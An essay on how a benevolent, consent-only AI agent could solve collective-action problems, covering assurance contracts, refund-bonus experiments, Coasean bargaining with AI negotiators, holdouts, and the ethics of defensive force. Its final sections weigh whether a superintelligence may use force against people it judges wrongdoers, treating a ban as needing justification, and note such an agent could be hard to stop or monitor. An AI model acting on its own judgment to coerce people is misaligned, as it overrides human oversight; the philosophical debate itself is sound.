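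A contract that binds only if all ten farmers sign can achieve the same gain without the payment. If the other nine have signed, a farmer who refuses gets 0 instead of 3.6, because nobody works without his signature. If he signs, he gets 3. The contract turns a free-rider problem into a coordination problem, which promises can solve without any payment.

Monderer and Tennenholtz's interested party could not use this contract, because it changes the rules and binds people to act. A consent-only agent can use it, since such an agent may administer signed agreements and hold a deposit from each farmer in case he signs and then stays home. The contract gives every farmer a veto, which he might use to demand a larger share.

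The price of 6 may be too high an estimate for real people. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, cite an analysis of an experiment and 17 replications. In it, 62 percent of participants were conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. Such a farmer needs assurance more than he needs the 0.6. The agent would still have to find out which farmers are conditional cooperators.

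### Assurance contracts and refund bonuses

An assurance contract is an agreement that binds only if enough people join. Crowdfunding websites use a version of it, returning everyone's money if a project misses its target. Tabarrok points out that such a contract can have two equilibria, one in which everyone joins and one in which nobody does. Suppose a mayor announces that work on a dike will begin only if everyone in town agrees to help. If signing takes even a short walk to the town hall, people who expect others to refuse will stay home, which makes that expectation correct.

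Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, pays the people who signed if it fails. An entrepreneur offers the contract to N people. If fewer than a threshold of K people accept, the entrepreneur pays F to each person who did. If K or more accept, each of them pays a price S and the entrepreneur provides a good worth V to each of the N people.

Suppose the threshold is the whole group and S is less than V. A person who accepts gets V − S if everyone else accepts and F if anyone refuses. A person who refuses gets nothing, so accepting is best whatever they expect the others to do. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok gives the example of ten people who each value an $800 good at $100. All ten sign up to pay $80, so each gains $20 and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus.

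The zero-cost result also applies to the decision to sign. For the drainage contract, the agent could promise each signatory 0.1 if any farmer refuses. A farmer who signs then gets 3 if all the others sign and 0.1 if any of them refuses, while a farmer who refuses gets 0.

A profit-seeking entrepreneur would set the price S just below V and keep almost all the gain, although Tabarrok expects competition to push the price down towards cost. A benevolent agent could charge the cost from the start, or less if it wanted to contribute.

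Free riding comes back when the threshold is lower than the whole group. If eight of the ten people are enough, each would like to be one of the two who don't pay. There are 45 possible sets of eight, and for each set there is an equilibrium in which those eight sign and the other two refuse. All of these equilibria provide the good, but the contract doesn't specify which eight people should sign. A good from which the provider can exclude non-payers, such as a toll bridge, avoids this difficulty because people who refuse to pay can't use it.

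### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Cason and colleagues tested refund bonuses on students at Purdue University in groups of ten. Each student learned privately what a project was worth to them, a random amount between 20 and 100 experimental dollars (50 to one US dollar). Each project cost 300 and was worth about 600 on average to the group as a whole. The students had two minutes to pledge any amount, in as many steps as they liked, with a running total on their screens. If the pledges reached 300, every student received what the project was worth to them, including those who had pledged nothing.

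In every version, the students got their pledges back if the project fell short. In one version they also received a bonus of 20 percent of their pledges, and in another only pledges made in the first minute earned the bonus.

| | Refund only | Bonus on all pledges | Bonus on first-minute pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Share of possible gain achieved | 42% | 58% | 63% |
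| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonus bill per project | 0 | 21 | 13 |

Both kinds of bonus raised the funding rate, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance. The difference in the total paid in bonuses was clearer. When every pledge earned a bonus, students tended to wait until the last seconds, and some projects failed because too few people pledged at the end. The early deadline led students to pledge sooner. Without any bonus, projects that started slowly seldom recovered.

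The bonuses worked less well than theory suggests they could. According to Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, a group should always fund the project, and never collect a bonus, as long as the bonuses on offer do not exceed the project's net value. The later experiment easily met that condition, since bonuses could not exceed 60 and even the least valuable project was worth 169 more than it cost. Yet a third or more of the projects failed. The students agreed that somebody should pay, but they had two minutes, and no way to talk, to settle on one of the many ways of splitting 300 among ten people.

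An agent short of money might worry about the failures. Cason and colleagues calculate that a fundraiser who can build a project for 273 and asks for 300 would earn an average of 16.4 per project with early bonuses and 15.4 without them, so the early bonuses roughly pay for themselves. Bonuses on all pledges would cut earnings to 3.1.

These results come from students playing for small sums. Every project was designed to be worth funding, so the results don't show whether bonuses would also attract money to bad projects. A newer experiment by the same researchers involves a project that can go ahead only if enough owners agree to sell, even though an owner who refuses can earn more. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that by the second half of the sessions, groups with a bonus reached the required number of sales nearly twice as often as groups without one.

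### Observation, trust and collusion

The agent can reward only the cooperation it can observe. It could count the farmers who come to the dike, but might not know which of them are working hard. The group could agree to closer monitoring, though some people who would otherwise have joined may refuse to be watched.

People must also believe that the agent will pay. Many households around Homa Bay doubted even an outright gift of cash, and a promise of cash that depends on a future condition is easier to doubt. Another difficulty with zero-cost promises is that nobody sees the agent pay when they work. The agent could build a reputation by making some promises that it will have to pay, or deposit the money beforehand with someone the group already trusts.

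Larger promises could make up for weak trust. If the farmers think there is only a one-in-five chance that the agent will pay, a promise of 1.1 is worth 0.22 to them, and the agent would have to promise more than 5 to cover the loss from a wasted day. But large promises encourage collusion, a danger that Monderer and Tennenholtz mention without analysing. In their example, the two users could agree to both pick the fast provider, collect the promised 10, and have 16 to share rather than 10. Promises of 2 to the first user and 5 to the second would have been enough to make them split up, with nothing to gain from colluding. Promises this small can work for a trusted agent, but a distrusted one may need promises so large that anyone who does believe them would profit from colluding.

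The model also assumes that only one party makes promises. Rival promisers could steer the group toward different outcomes, and someone with worse aims could use the same technique against its members.

### Groups whose members' preferences are private

The price formula assumes that the agent knows everyone's payoffs. When it doesn't, it may be unable to bring about an equilibrium at any price. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which a player privately learns which of two situations he is in. The agent wants him to choose action U in the first situation and D in the second, whatever the other player does. For one of the other player's actions, D would pay him 7 more than U in the first situation, and U would pay him 1 more than D in the second. The agent would therefore have to offer at least 7 more for U than for D in the first situation, and at least 1 more for D than for U in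 the second. It can't do both, because it sees only the action and so must offer the same rewards in both situations. Some cases are easier, including certain auctions in which the seller never gives a buyer goods that add nothing to the value of his bid.

Private preferences also weaken the dominant assurance contract. Tabarrok considers people whose values for a good are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A profit-maximizing entrepreneur sets the threshold at about half the group, and the contract succeeds only about half the time, even when the good costs nothing to produce.

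Large groups make the problem worse. The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* finds that the expected profit in this case grows only with the square root of the number of people. Tabarrok writes that it grows in proportion to that number, but the square-root result follows from Tabarrok's own profit formula. With 100 people, the good is worth about 50 in total and the contract raises about 2. With 10,000 people, the good is worth about 5,000 and the contract raises about 20.

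People pay mainly because their own signature might decide whether the group reaches the threshold. When nobody knows who else will sign, the chance that the number of signatures exactly meets the threshold is about 8 percent with 100 people and 4 percent with 400, and it keeps shrinking as the group grows. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, find a similar effect when people differ in their private costs of joining and get nothing back if the effort fails. In their model, if success requires a fixed share of the group, even a tiny one, a large enough group achieves almost nothing.

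The loss largely disappears if the agent knows a minimum value that holds for everyone. If each person values the good at between $1 and $2, the contract can require everyone to sign at a price of $0.999 and raise almost a dollar per person. The LessWrong post suggests that artificial general intelligence could do better than a human entrepreneur by predicting people's preferences more accurately. A consent-only agent could use such predictions to set the terms of an offer, since people could still refuse it. But in a large population, a few people are likely to have no use for the good and would refuse any positive price.

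A commenter on the post, who has also worked on these contracts, concludes that large groups still need a benefactor. The agent could be that benefactor, but it would first have to find out whether the good is worth its cost. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought it "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", understating what a public good is worth to them to pay less. If the agent is paying, people have a reason to overstate the good's value instead, and may ask for a dike that none of them would have paid for.

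## Bargains that need everyone's agreement

The ten farmers in the previous section all wanted their dike. A dam is harder to arrange, because it floods the land of people who would rather keep it. A consent-only agent can offer to pay these people, but if the dam needs every strip of land in the valley, any one owner can stop it by refusing. Railways and power lines have the same problem.

Such projects may fail because bargaining with so many people is slow and expensive. If that were the only reason, a superintelligence that made bargaining fast and almost free would make most of them feasible.

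### The Coase theorem

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that when one person's activity harms another, the two could often settle the conflict by a private deal. Suppose a tannery earns 100 a year and its fumes cost the laundry next door 60. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the tannery can buy its permission for between 60 and 100, and both gain. If the tannery has a right to emit fumes, the laundry would pay at most 60 to stop them, which is less than the tannery would lose by stopping, so the tannery keeps working. If the fumes cost the laundry 130 instead, the tannery stops no matter which of them holds the right.

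According to the Coase theorem, when bargaining takes no time, effort or money, the parties reach the outcome with the largest total gain, whoever holds the legal rights at the start. The starting rights still affect who pays whom, and so who ends up richer.

Real bargains have transaction costs, which are the costs of finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and making people keep to them. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that societies turned to central planners and blunt rules because these costs were too high. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

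### What cheap bargaining could achieve

Krier imagines that everyone has a personal AI agent that knows what they want and can negotiate with millions of other agents. Suppose a family with an asthmatic child lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's agent sets a price for diesel fumes, and a truck's agent immediately decides whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, the agents on the street lower their prices to let her through, whereas a ban on traffic would apply equally to her trip and the truck's.

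Agents could also organise people who are now too scattered to bargain. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting the increase. A developer who wants to put up an ugly building would have to offer enough for every homeowner to agree, and would build only if the site was worth that much to him.

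Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues add in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could make better market designs practical. Economists have long had a procedure for matching workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they got. It requires everyone to rank a huge number of options, which few people have the patience to do. An AI agent could work out the ranking from a description of what the person wants.

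A superintelligence could give everyone a negotiator of this kind for free, and people could decline to use it. Much of what Krier hopes for seems achievable in disputes among a few neighbours over noise, parking or delivery routes.

Easier bargaining also has drawbacks. Shahidi and colleagues warn that AI can flood employers with customised job applications, making it harder to pick the right candidate. They also note that people like to settle quickly because their time is scarce, whereas an AI agent can keep many negotiations going for months. That should help someone looking for a flat, but would also make it easier for a landowner to hold out.

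### An experiment with bartering agents

Imas and Krishnan tested whether language-model agents could trade efficiently by barter. Each agent started with one good, wanted a different one, and could take one action per round. Small groups did well, but with 8 to 12 agents fewer than half of the trades succeeded. Each agent had to find a partner who had the good it wanted and would take its own good in return. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, reaching 66 with 12 agents.

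A central planner improved the results only slightly, and letting the agents issue IOUs did little more. The agents never used the IOUs as money, although the models could explain in conversation why that would make sense. When Imas and Krishnan added money and an exchange for bids and offers, every trade succeeded.

An agent that acts only by consent could remove this obstacle by running the exchange itself, and newer models might barter better anyway. But the experiment tested only whether its agents could find suitable partners. In most price negotiations, people also gain by hiding how much they want the deal.

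### Two traders who hide their values

Krier mentions that an airline can't tell whether a passenger's nut allergy is life-threatening or a mild inconvenience. He expects AI agents to convey accurately how serious each passenger's need is. A medical record might show how severe an allergy is, but no record shows how much a homeowner values her view. Even if her AI agent knew exactly how much the view was worth to her, it would often serve her best by naming a higher figure.

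Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) prove in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that this temptation prevents some good trades whatever the rules of the bargaining. They consider a seller with one object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the probabilities of the other's possible values. Each takes part only if they don't expect to lose by it, and no outsider adds money. If the ranges of their possible values overlap, and every value within each range is possible, no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

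Suppose the seller's and buyer's values for the object are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both traders name a price in secret. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices, and otherwise the seller keeps the object. In one equilibrium of this game, a seller whose value is v asks for (2/3)v + 1/4, and a buyer whose value is w offers (2/3)w + 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.4 therefore asks for about 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although they could have shared a gain of 0.2.

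In this equilibrium they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no procedure that pays for itself does better on average. If every good trade took place, the expected gain would be 1/6. The gap d between the buyer's value and the seller's has density 1 − d when it is positive, so the best self-financing procedure achieves

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which equals 9/64.

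The traders get 27/32, or about 84 percent, of the possible gain. They miss 44 percent of the good trades, but those are the trades that offered the least gain.

An outside sponsor could secure the missing trades by asking both traders for their values. If the buyer's value is higher, the sponsor pays the seller the buyer's value and charges the buyer the seller's value. For example, if the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.6, the seller receives 0.6, the buyer pays 0.4 and the sponsor covers the difference of 0.2. Neither trader gains by lying, because a trader's own report affects whether the trade happens but not the price they pay or receive. The sponsor always pays the full gain from the trade, which averages 1/6, and no procedure that achieves every good trade can cost less.

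The traders receive this payment, so it isn't wasted. But each dollar the sponsor spends raises the total gain from trade by only about 16 cents compared with the best self-financing procedure. A sponsor with other good uses for its money should usually use that procedure and accept the smaller gain. Who runs the bargaining matters more. A profit-maximizing broker allows a trade only when the two values differ by at least 1/2, which achieves just half of the possible gain.

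Better information can remove the need for a subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller values the item at either 1 or 4 and the buyer values it at either 0 or 3. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a fixed price of 2 lets them trade without a subsidy.

### Why large groups do worse

With hidden values, two traders lose about a sixth of the possible gain, but a large group can lose nearly all of it. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) study a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. Each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose from a yes, and one person's value reveals nothing about another's. Under mild conditions, the probability that the group reaches an efficient yes falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples,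 this happens even though everyone knows a yes would be efficient.

Suppose a town plans to collect money from those who gain from a project and use it to compensate those who lose. The gainers will be tempted to understate their gains, and the losers to overstate their losses. The one advantage of honesty is that a lie might stop a project the liar would have profited from. As with signatures on an assurance contract, this advantage shrinks as the group grows, while a successful lie is worth as much as before.

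*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) extends the result to groups in which neighbours may have similar preferences. The extension assumes honest reporting, among other conditions.

- People may know a lot about their neighbours, but their own preferences tell them almost nothing about the group as a whole.
- The procedure is anonymous, so the decision depends on how many people report each preference and not on who they are.
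- The procedure is consistent, which roughly means that all sufficiently large groups reach similar decisions.
- The group finances its own payments, at least on average.

They prove that as the group grows, the amount of change and each person's payment both approach fixed levels that don't depend on anyone's preferences. The group therefore can't direct compensation to the people who lose, and it can't afford to compensate everyone. In a large group, somebody is almost certain to lose. If that person has a veto, the amount of change shrinks to nothing, and if the group overrules them, the bargain is no longer voluntary.

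In one of their examples, each person has a three-quarters chance of gaining 1 from a change and a one-quarter chance of losing 1. The average gain is 1/2, so in a large group the change is almost certainly worth making. But the chance that even the best voluntary procedure brings it about falls in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size. This is because nobody can tell which people to compensate, even though everyone can see that the change is good.

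Lehrer and Neeman find a real case in American oil fields. Running a field as a single unit is generally more efficient than letting each owner drill separately, and owners broadly agree that it is. Yet as late as 1975, more than a century after oil was first discovered in the United States, up to 60 percent of fields in Oklahoma and 80 percent in Texas were still not fully unified.

The assumption of anonymity might not hold for a superintelligence. When people's preferences are correlated, a planner who knows exactly how they are correlated can check one person's report against another's and reward or penalise people accordingly. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that anyone could gather such detailed knowledge about a large group, but a superintelligence might. The method does not work when people's preferences are independent, and Mailath and Postlewaite's result for that case does not rely on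 anonymity.

### What a rich sponsor can buy

A group that cannot finance its own bargain may still succeed with outside money. Suppose a sponsor needs a strip of land from each of n owners, and each owner's cost of giving it up is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sponsor doesn't know these costs, so it offers everyone the same price p. If each owner accepts when the price is above their cost, the chance that all n accept is pⁿ.

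| Price offered to each owner | Chance that all 10 accept | Chance that all 100 accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | almost zero |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Offering each owner a price of 1 always succeeds, but it is twice the average cost. With 100 owners, the sponsor pays 100 for land worth about 50 to them. Asking each owner to name a price wouldn't help, because when one owner's answer has little effect on whether the project goes ahead, an owner with a cost of 0.2 has a strong incentive to say 1.

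Suppose the dam is worth 70 to the people downstream and costs the owners about 50. It is worth building, but the people downstream can't pay 100 out of a benefit of 70. If a sponsor adds 30, the dam goes ahead and everyone in the valley gains or breaks even. The sponsor can be fairly sure that the dam is worthwhile without knowing any owner's cost, because the total for 100 owners with independent costs lies between about 44 and 56 in 95 percent of cases.

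The example assumes that every owner would sell at some price. Some people wouldn't, like the householder near Homa Bay who refused free money on principle. If one person in a hundred would refuse any sum, most groups of 100 will contain at least one such person, and raising the offer can't get everyone in those groups to agree.

Having several possible sites would help more. If any of ten valleys would do, each with ten owners, then all the owners in at least one valley would accept an offer of 0.9 per owner about 99 percent of the time. A superintelligence that is good at engineering might often be able to redesign a project so that no single person's land is essential.

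### Predicting each owner's price

A sponsor with good predictions can spend less. If it can predict each owner's cost to within 0.05, it can offer each owner the predicted cost plus 0.05, which is always enough, and pay an average of 0.55 instead of 1. The people downstream could then pay for the dam themselves, since the 100 owners would receive about 55 in total and the dam is worth 70. The sponsor could also identify valleys where someone will never sell, and look elsewhere before raising anyone's hopes.

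But paying people only slightly more than their minimum can be unfair. Krier notes that a poor farmer might sell a right cheaply because he needs the cash now. A sponsor that priced its offers this way would pay the poorest owners the least for similar land. A benevolent sponsor that can afford it could instead offer everyone the same generous price and use its predictions only to check that this price is high enough.

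Owners also have a reason to exaggerate their attachment to their land if they know that the sponsor judges it from what they say and do.

### Holding out for more

A sponsor can know what the land is worth to an owner and still not know what offer the owner will accept. Lehrer and Neeman assume that people veto only decisions that would make them worse off than the status quo, which excludes anyone who refuses a good offer in the hope of a better one. Their result therefore does not depend on such holdouts, who make agreement harder still.

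A sponsor known to be rich is especially vulnerable to holdouts because it can't plausibly say that it has run out of money. Suppose the dam is worth 300, as in the first section, and 99 of the 100 owners have agreed to sell for 1 each. The sponsor would still gain by paying the last owner any price below 201. If that owner knows this, he may refuse an offer of 1 even though his land is worth only 0.5 to him. Every owner would therefore like to be the last to sign.

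Better prediction doesn't solve this either. A sponsor might foresee that one owner will settle for 2 and another will hold out for 50. If it pays them what they demand, it rewards holding out, and other owners will learn to do the same.

The sponsor could instead promise in advance that if it raises its offer to one owner, it will raise its offer to every owner by the same amount. Paying each owner more than 3 would then cost more than the dam is worth, so the last owner could hope for at most 3 instead of 201. The sponsor could also set a deadline and commit to spending the money elsewhere if anyone refuses. Conditional promises like those in the previous section can then make signing the best choice for each owner.

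Such commitments work only if people believe them, and a benevolent sponsor may struggle to convince anyone that it would let the valley flood. If someone still refuses, the sponsor has to choose between keeping its word and building the dam. Building it would save the valley but encourage holdouts in every later project.

Secrecy is another way to prevent holdouts. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of Disney, which bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that the owners could not raise their prices. A consent-only agent that follows the disclosure rule from the first section couldn't do this, because it has good reason to think the owners would answer differently if they knew who was buying and why.

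Refund bonuses reduced holding out in the laboratory experiment with reluctant sellers described in the previous section, which is some evidence that better offers can reduce it. However, an owner may have more power in a real project that needs every strip of land.

### Krier's remedies for holdouts

Krier expects some homeowners to demand absurd prices, and his first remedy is a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Every member receives the same price. Krier argues that members have reason to be honest, because exaggerating could prevent the deal and wouldn't increase their own payment.

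Membership is voluntary, so a consent-only agent could run such a club. But Krier's argument fails for the member with the highest minimum. If nobody is to receive less than their minimum, the common price must be at least that member's figure, so he can raise his own payment by exaggerating. Even if everyone is honest, the highest of 100 costs spread evenly between 0 and 1 is about 0.99 on average. The club would therefore ask for about 99 in total, barely less than the 100 the sponsor would pay by offering everyone 1.

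The members could agree beforehand to accept a lower price, such as one that satisfies 90 percent of them. They would all have consented to that rule, even if some later regretted it. But people who expect to be among the other 10 percent would have good reason not to join, and the project would still need their land.

Krier also hopes that residents who would gain from a project will bargain directly with the holdouts. But these residents face a free-rider problem of their own. *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato, 2008) illustrates this with two people who have 3 and 4 units of money and can buy a good that both will enjoy. If both join an efficient scheme, the first pays 2 and the second pays 3, and the first scores about 4.2 on the paper's measure of well-being. If the first stays out, the second still buys 3 units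 of the good, and the first scores about 5.2 because she enjoys them for free. The second would also prefer to stay out if the first took part.

Saijo and Yamato show that the conditions under which everyone wants to join become rarer as the group grows, and eventually disappear. They also describe a finding by Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson that even very small transaction costs can prevent the efficient outcome when people can choose whether to take part in a bargain. AI agents that reduce transaction costs to nearly zero might therefore still achieve much less than the Coase theorem predicts when there are none.

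Krier's other remedies make it expensive to refuse. People who keep naming very high prices would pay a regular fee equal to a percentage of the price they claim. At 1 percent a year, a homeowner who claims her $400,000 house is worth $10 million to her would pay $100,000 a year, compared with $4,000 if she claimed $400,000. The fee would discourage bluffing, but it would also charge her if she truly wouldn't sell for less than $10 million. She can't decline the fee, so an agent that acts only with consent can't impose it.

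The agent could try a voluntary version by paying owners to name a selling price in advance, with higher payments for lower prices. For example, it might pay 1 percent a year of the amount by which the price falls below $1 million. An owner who names $400,000 would receive $6,000 a year, and one who names $900,000 would receive $1,000. This would give owners a reason not to exaggerate. They would be free to decline, but an owner who declined could still block a project later. The scheme would also have to start before anyone knew about a particular project.

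Krier would also make any coalition that vetoes a project reimburse everyone else for what they lose. A homeowner who wanted to keep her house would then owe money to people she had made no agreement with. The rule would deter holdouts by taking away their right to refuse without paying, which again requires compulsion. This is consistent with Krier's view, since he leaves the choice of starting rights to democratic politics and the enforcement of contracts to the state. A consent-only agent could use the rule only among people who had agreed to it beforehand.

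### Splitting the right between both sides

The way the law divides rights can make voluntary bargaining easier. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, considers a factory that pollutes a town. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents must pay it to stop, and they will understate how strongly they object. If each resident has a right to clean air, the factory must pay them for permission to pollute, and they will overstate their objection.

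Neeman's solution is to split the right. The factory may produce up to a certain level, and any resident can insist that it go no further. A resident then has reasons both to overstate and to understate her dislike of pollution, and at a suitable level these reasons cancel out. Voluntary bargaining can then reach the efficient result without outside money. But the level may have to be set very precisely. In an example with 15 residents, it has to lie between 53.1 and 53.8 percent of full production, and after a small change in how profits and well-being respond to production, no level works.

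When no level works, a little force may be enough. Neeman measures coercion by how much worse off people expect to be than their rights would have guaranteed. In a simplified version of his model, only the factory is coerced, it still makes a profit, and the coercion shrinks very quickly as the town grows. A consent-only agent isn't allowed to use even this much force, so it can lose a large benefit to avoid a tiny infringement.

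The agent also can't split the right itself. If every resident already has a right to clean air, the agent would have to buy part of that right from each one, and any resident could refuse to sell. It can help most where the law has already divided a right at a suitable level, because it could then act as the mediator, possibly without force or a subsidy.

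## People harmed by someone else's refusal

Many refusals do the most harm to someone other than the person who refuses. If one owner refuses to sell his field and a dam can't be built as a result, the people downstream continue to be flooded, although they had no say in his decision. How much a consent-only agent can do for those people depends on what the refuser is doing.

- A jailer who keeps an innocent prisoner locked up, or a man who keeps beating his partner, refuses to stop a wrong.
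- A person with a dangerous infection who declines treatment and still goes out refuses to stop endangering others, though he may wish them no harm.
- A person who won't donate the bone marrow that could save a relative withholds help that only he can give. He did not cause the illness.

The owner by the river did not cause the floods, just as the marrow donor did not cause the patient's illness, but the owner is withholding land rather than part of his body.

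### McFall v. Shimp

Robert McFall had a rare bone marrow disease and was unlikely to survive without a transplant. Tests identified only one suitable donor, his cousin David Shimp, who refused. According to Quimbee's *McFall v. Shimp*, a summary for law students, Shimp was afraid of the anaesthetic and of lasting pain, and he worried that chemicals at work might have damaged his ability to regrow marrow. McFall asked a court to make Shimp take further tests and eventually donate.

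In *McFall v. Shimp* (July 1978), a judge of the Pennsylvania Court of Common Pleas refused to order Shimp to donate bone marrow to McFall. He held that the common law imposes no legal duty to rescue another person. He admitted that this rule seems "revolting in a moral sense" and called Shimp's refusal "morally indefensible". But he thought that a society that exists to protect individuals cannot take living tissue from one of them by force to keep another alive, and he feared that a rule allowing this would have no limits. He did not say whether McFall could have sued Shimp for damages.

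His fear about limits is the weaker of his two reasons, because a legislature could restrict the duty to tissue that grows back and to cases where a life is at stake. His other reason resembles Nozick's objection to sacrificing one person for another, and it applies even to a small operation. An agent that followed only ordinary side constraints would therefore also have had to accept Shimp's refusal.

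Some philosophers would give less protection to people who refuse to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a case in which Jimmy is drowning and Sally won't pull him out because she doesn't want to get her shoes wet. Jimmy can throw a rock that knocks her into the river and drag himself out over her body, but piranhas will then eat one of her fingers. Several writers think he may do this, because her refusal of an easy rescue made her responsible for his situation. Others would limit what he may impose on her to the burden she originally had a duty to bear. On either view, force can be permissible against someone who refuses to help. Shimp's position would depend on how much he owed McFall, and donating marrow is a much greater burden than getting one's shoes wet.

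### Whose consent the rule requires

If the agent needed the consent of everyone it affected, it could do almost nothing. Even a free cure hurts the company that sells the old treatment. To be workable, the rule must require consent only from the people the agent acts on. It must also allow ordinary risks, since a truck delivering vaccines might hit a pedestrian. The philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that careful driving violates nobody's rights, because no one is entitled to have others refrain from it.

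Freeing a prisoner by force means acting on the jailer, so the consent-only rule requires the jailer's consent. Most accounts of defending others don't require the wrongdoer's consent, though several theorists hold that a rescuer needs the victim's consent, or at least that the victim must not have validly refused. If a man is beating his five adult children and only one wants help, many people think a rescuer may step in for that one. The consent-only rule forbids this unless the father also consents. The agent can still offer that child a place to stay, and the other four can make their own decisions.

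### Does a wrongdoer's refusal count?

There is a simple argument that the jailer's refusal carries no weight.

1. A refusal binds other people only if it concerns something the refuser has a right to decide.
2. The jailer has no right to decide whether an innocent person stays locked up.
3. His refusal to release the prisoner therefore binds nobody.
4. The prisoner has agreed to the rescue.
5. The agent therefore has all the consent it needs.

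The agent may have to break the jailer's lock or hold his arm, and the jailer normally has a right to decide what happens to both. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a person committing a wrong loses his right against any proportionate force needed to stop it. Most philosophers who write about self-defence accept something like this.

The usual objection to letting the agent use force against wrongdoers is that somebody has to decide who they are. A jailer, for example, will claim that his prisoner is guilty. If the agent may decide for itself, it can coerce anyone it considers guilty, which is the power that the rule against force was meant to deny it.

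Better knowledge would prevent some mistakes. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a homeowner who has seen news of an escaped murderer takes aim at his innocent twin, who has rung her doorbell to ask for a phone. A superintelligence might well know about the twin. But even an agent that knew all the facts would have to choose between rival theories of who loses the right not to be harmed.

- On the culpability account, only people who are to blame for the threat they pose lose this right.
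- On the responsibility account, which Jeff McMahan defends, people can also lose it by knowingly doing something risky. He applies this even to a careful driver whose car goes out of control through no fault of hers.
- On Judith Jarvis Thomson's account, anyone who will otherwise kill an innocent person loses it, even an innocent threat like the man falling down Nozick's well.

All three accounts allow force against someone who spreads a deadly infection on purpose. Only Thomson's clearly allows it against a carrier who doesn't know he is infected. A carrier who knows he is infected but is afraid of the treatment is harder to classify.

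The argument and the reply can both be right. The jailer might have no grounds to complain about a rescue, and it could still be wise to forbid this particular rescuer to act. But then the reason for the rule can't be respect for the jailer's consent.

### Why a ban on defensive force needs its own argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly everyone except strict pacifists agrees that defensive force is sometimes permissible. Most deontologists agree, because their side constraints protect people from being sacrificed for others, and they don't think an attacker is being sacrificed. He has no right to fight back against a justified defence and no claim to compensation afterwards. Thomson calls the loss of his right not to be harmed "entirely impersonal", meaning that a stranger may use force against him just as the victim may. Some writers think strangers have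 a duty to do so if the burden on them isn't excessive.

The two main limits on defensive force are that it must be proportionate and necessary. Killing someone to stop a slap is disproportionate, and killing an attacker is unnecessary if breaking his arm would work as well. The necessity limit would restrict a superintelligence more than it restricts people. A karate expert who can harmlessly knock an attacker out may not shoot him, and a superintelligence would often have even gentler options, such as jamming an attacker's gun. The ban on force therefore rules out some rescues that would hurt hardly anyone, so it needs a strong justification.

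One possible justification for a complete ban is that the agent might be mistaken, but people also make mistakes and are still allowed to defend others. Fallibility seems to support requiring very good evidence instead, although an agent that repeated one mistake in thousands of places would do far more damage than a single bystander.

Another objection is that nobody has given the agent the authority to intervene. According to Trejo-Mathys in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law*, the philosopher of democracy David Estlund grants that some people know more than others about political questions but denies that this entitles them to make the law. Yet a passer-by needs no official position to pull an attacker off his victim. Legitimacy matters more if the agent intervenes everywhere, because it would then decide which rights to enforce, as a police force does.

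Fear of unchecked power is a better reason for a complete ban on force. If a passer-by attacks the wrong man, other people can stop him and a court can punish him, but perhaps nobody could stop a superintelligence. A complete ban is also easier to monitor. Observers can often tell whether an agent has used force, but to tell whether it used force only against wrongdoers, they would have to investigate every case, perhaps with evidence the agent supplied.

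This reason would be much weaker if independent courts could authorise and reverse the agent's actions. On this reasoning, the prisoner's continued imprisonment is a harm accepted for the sake of a safer rule, and freeing him would not necessarily be wrong.

### Property rules and liability rules

Other refusals raise the question of whether a person may be overruled if compensated. A property rule forbids this and a liability rule allows it. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, stress that under a liability rule a court or another public body, rather than the holder, sets the price. The law often combines the two rules. A homeowner can refuse to sell to a private buyer, but she can't stop a government from taking the land for a road if it compensates her.

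"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" illustrates the case for liability rules with a tract of land that 1,000 people own in equal parcels. Each owner values his parcel at $8,000, and 100,000 townspeople would pay an average of $100 each to turn the tract into a park. The park is worth $10 million and costs the owners $8 million, but it may fail because some owners hold out for a share of the difference. Under a liability rule, the government can avoid this problem by taking the land at its assessed value. But it may underpay an owner who demands $12,000 because his land really is worth that much to him.

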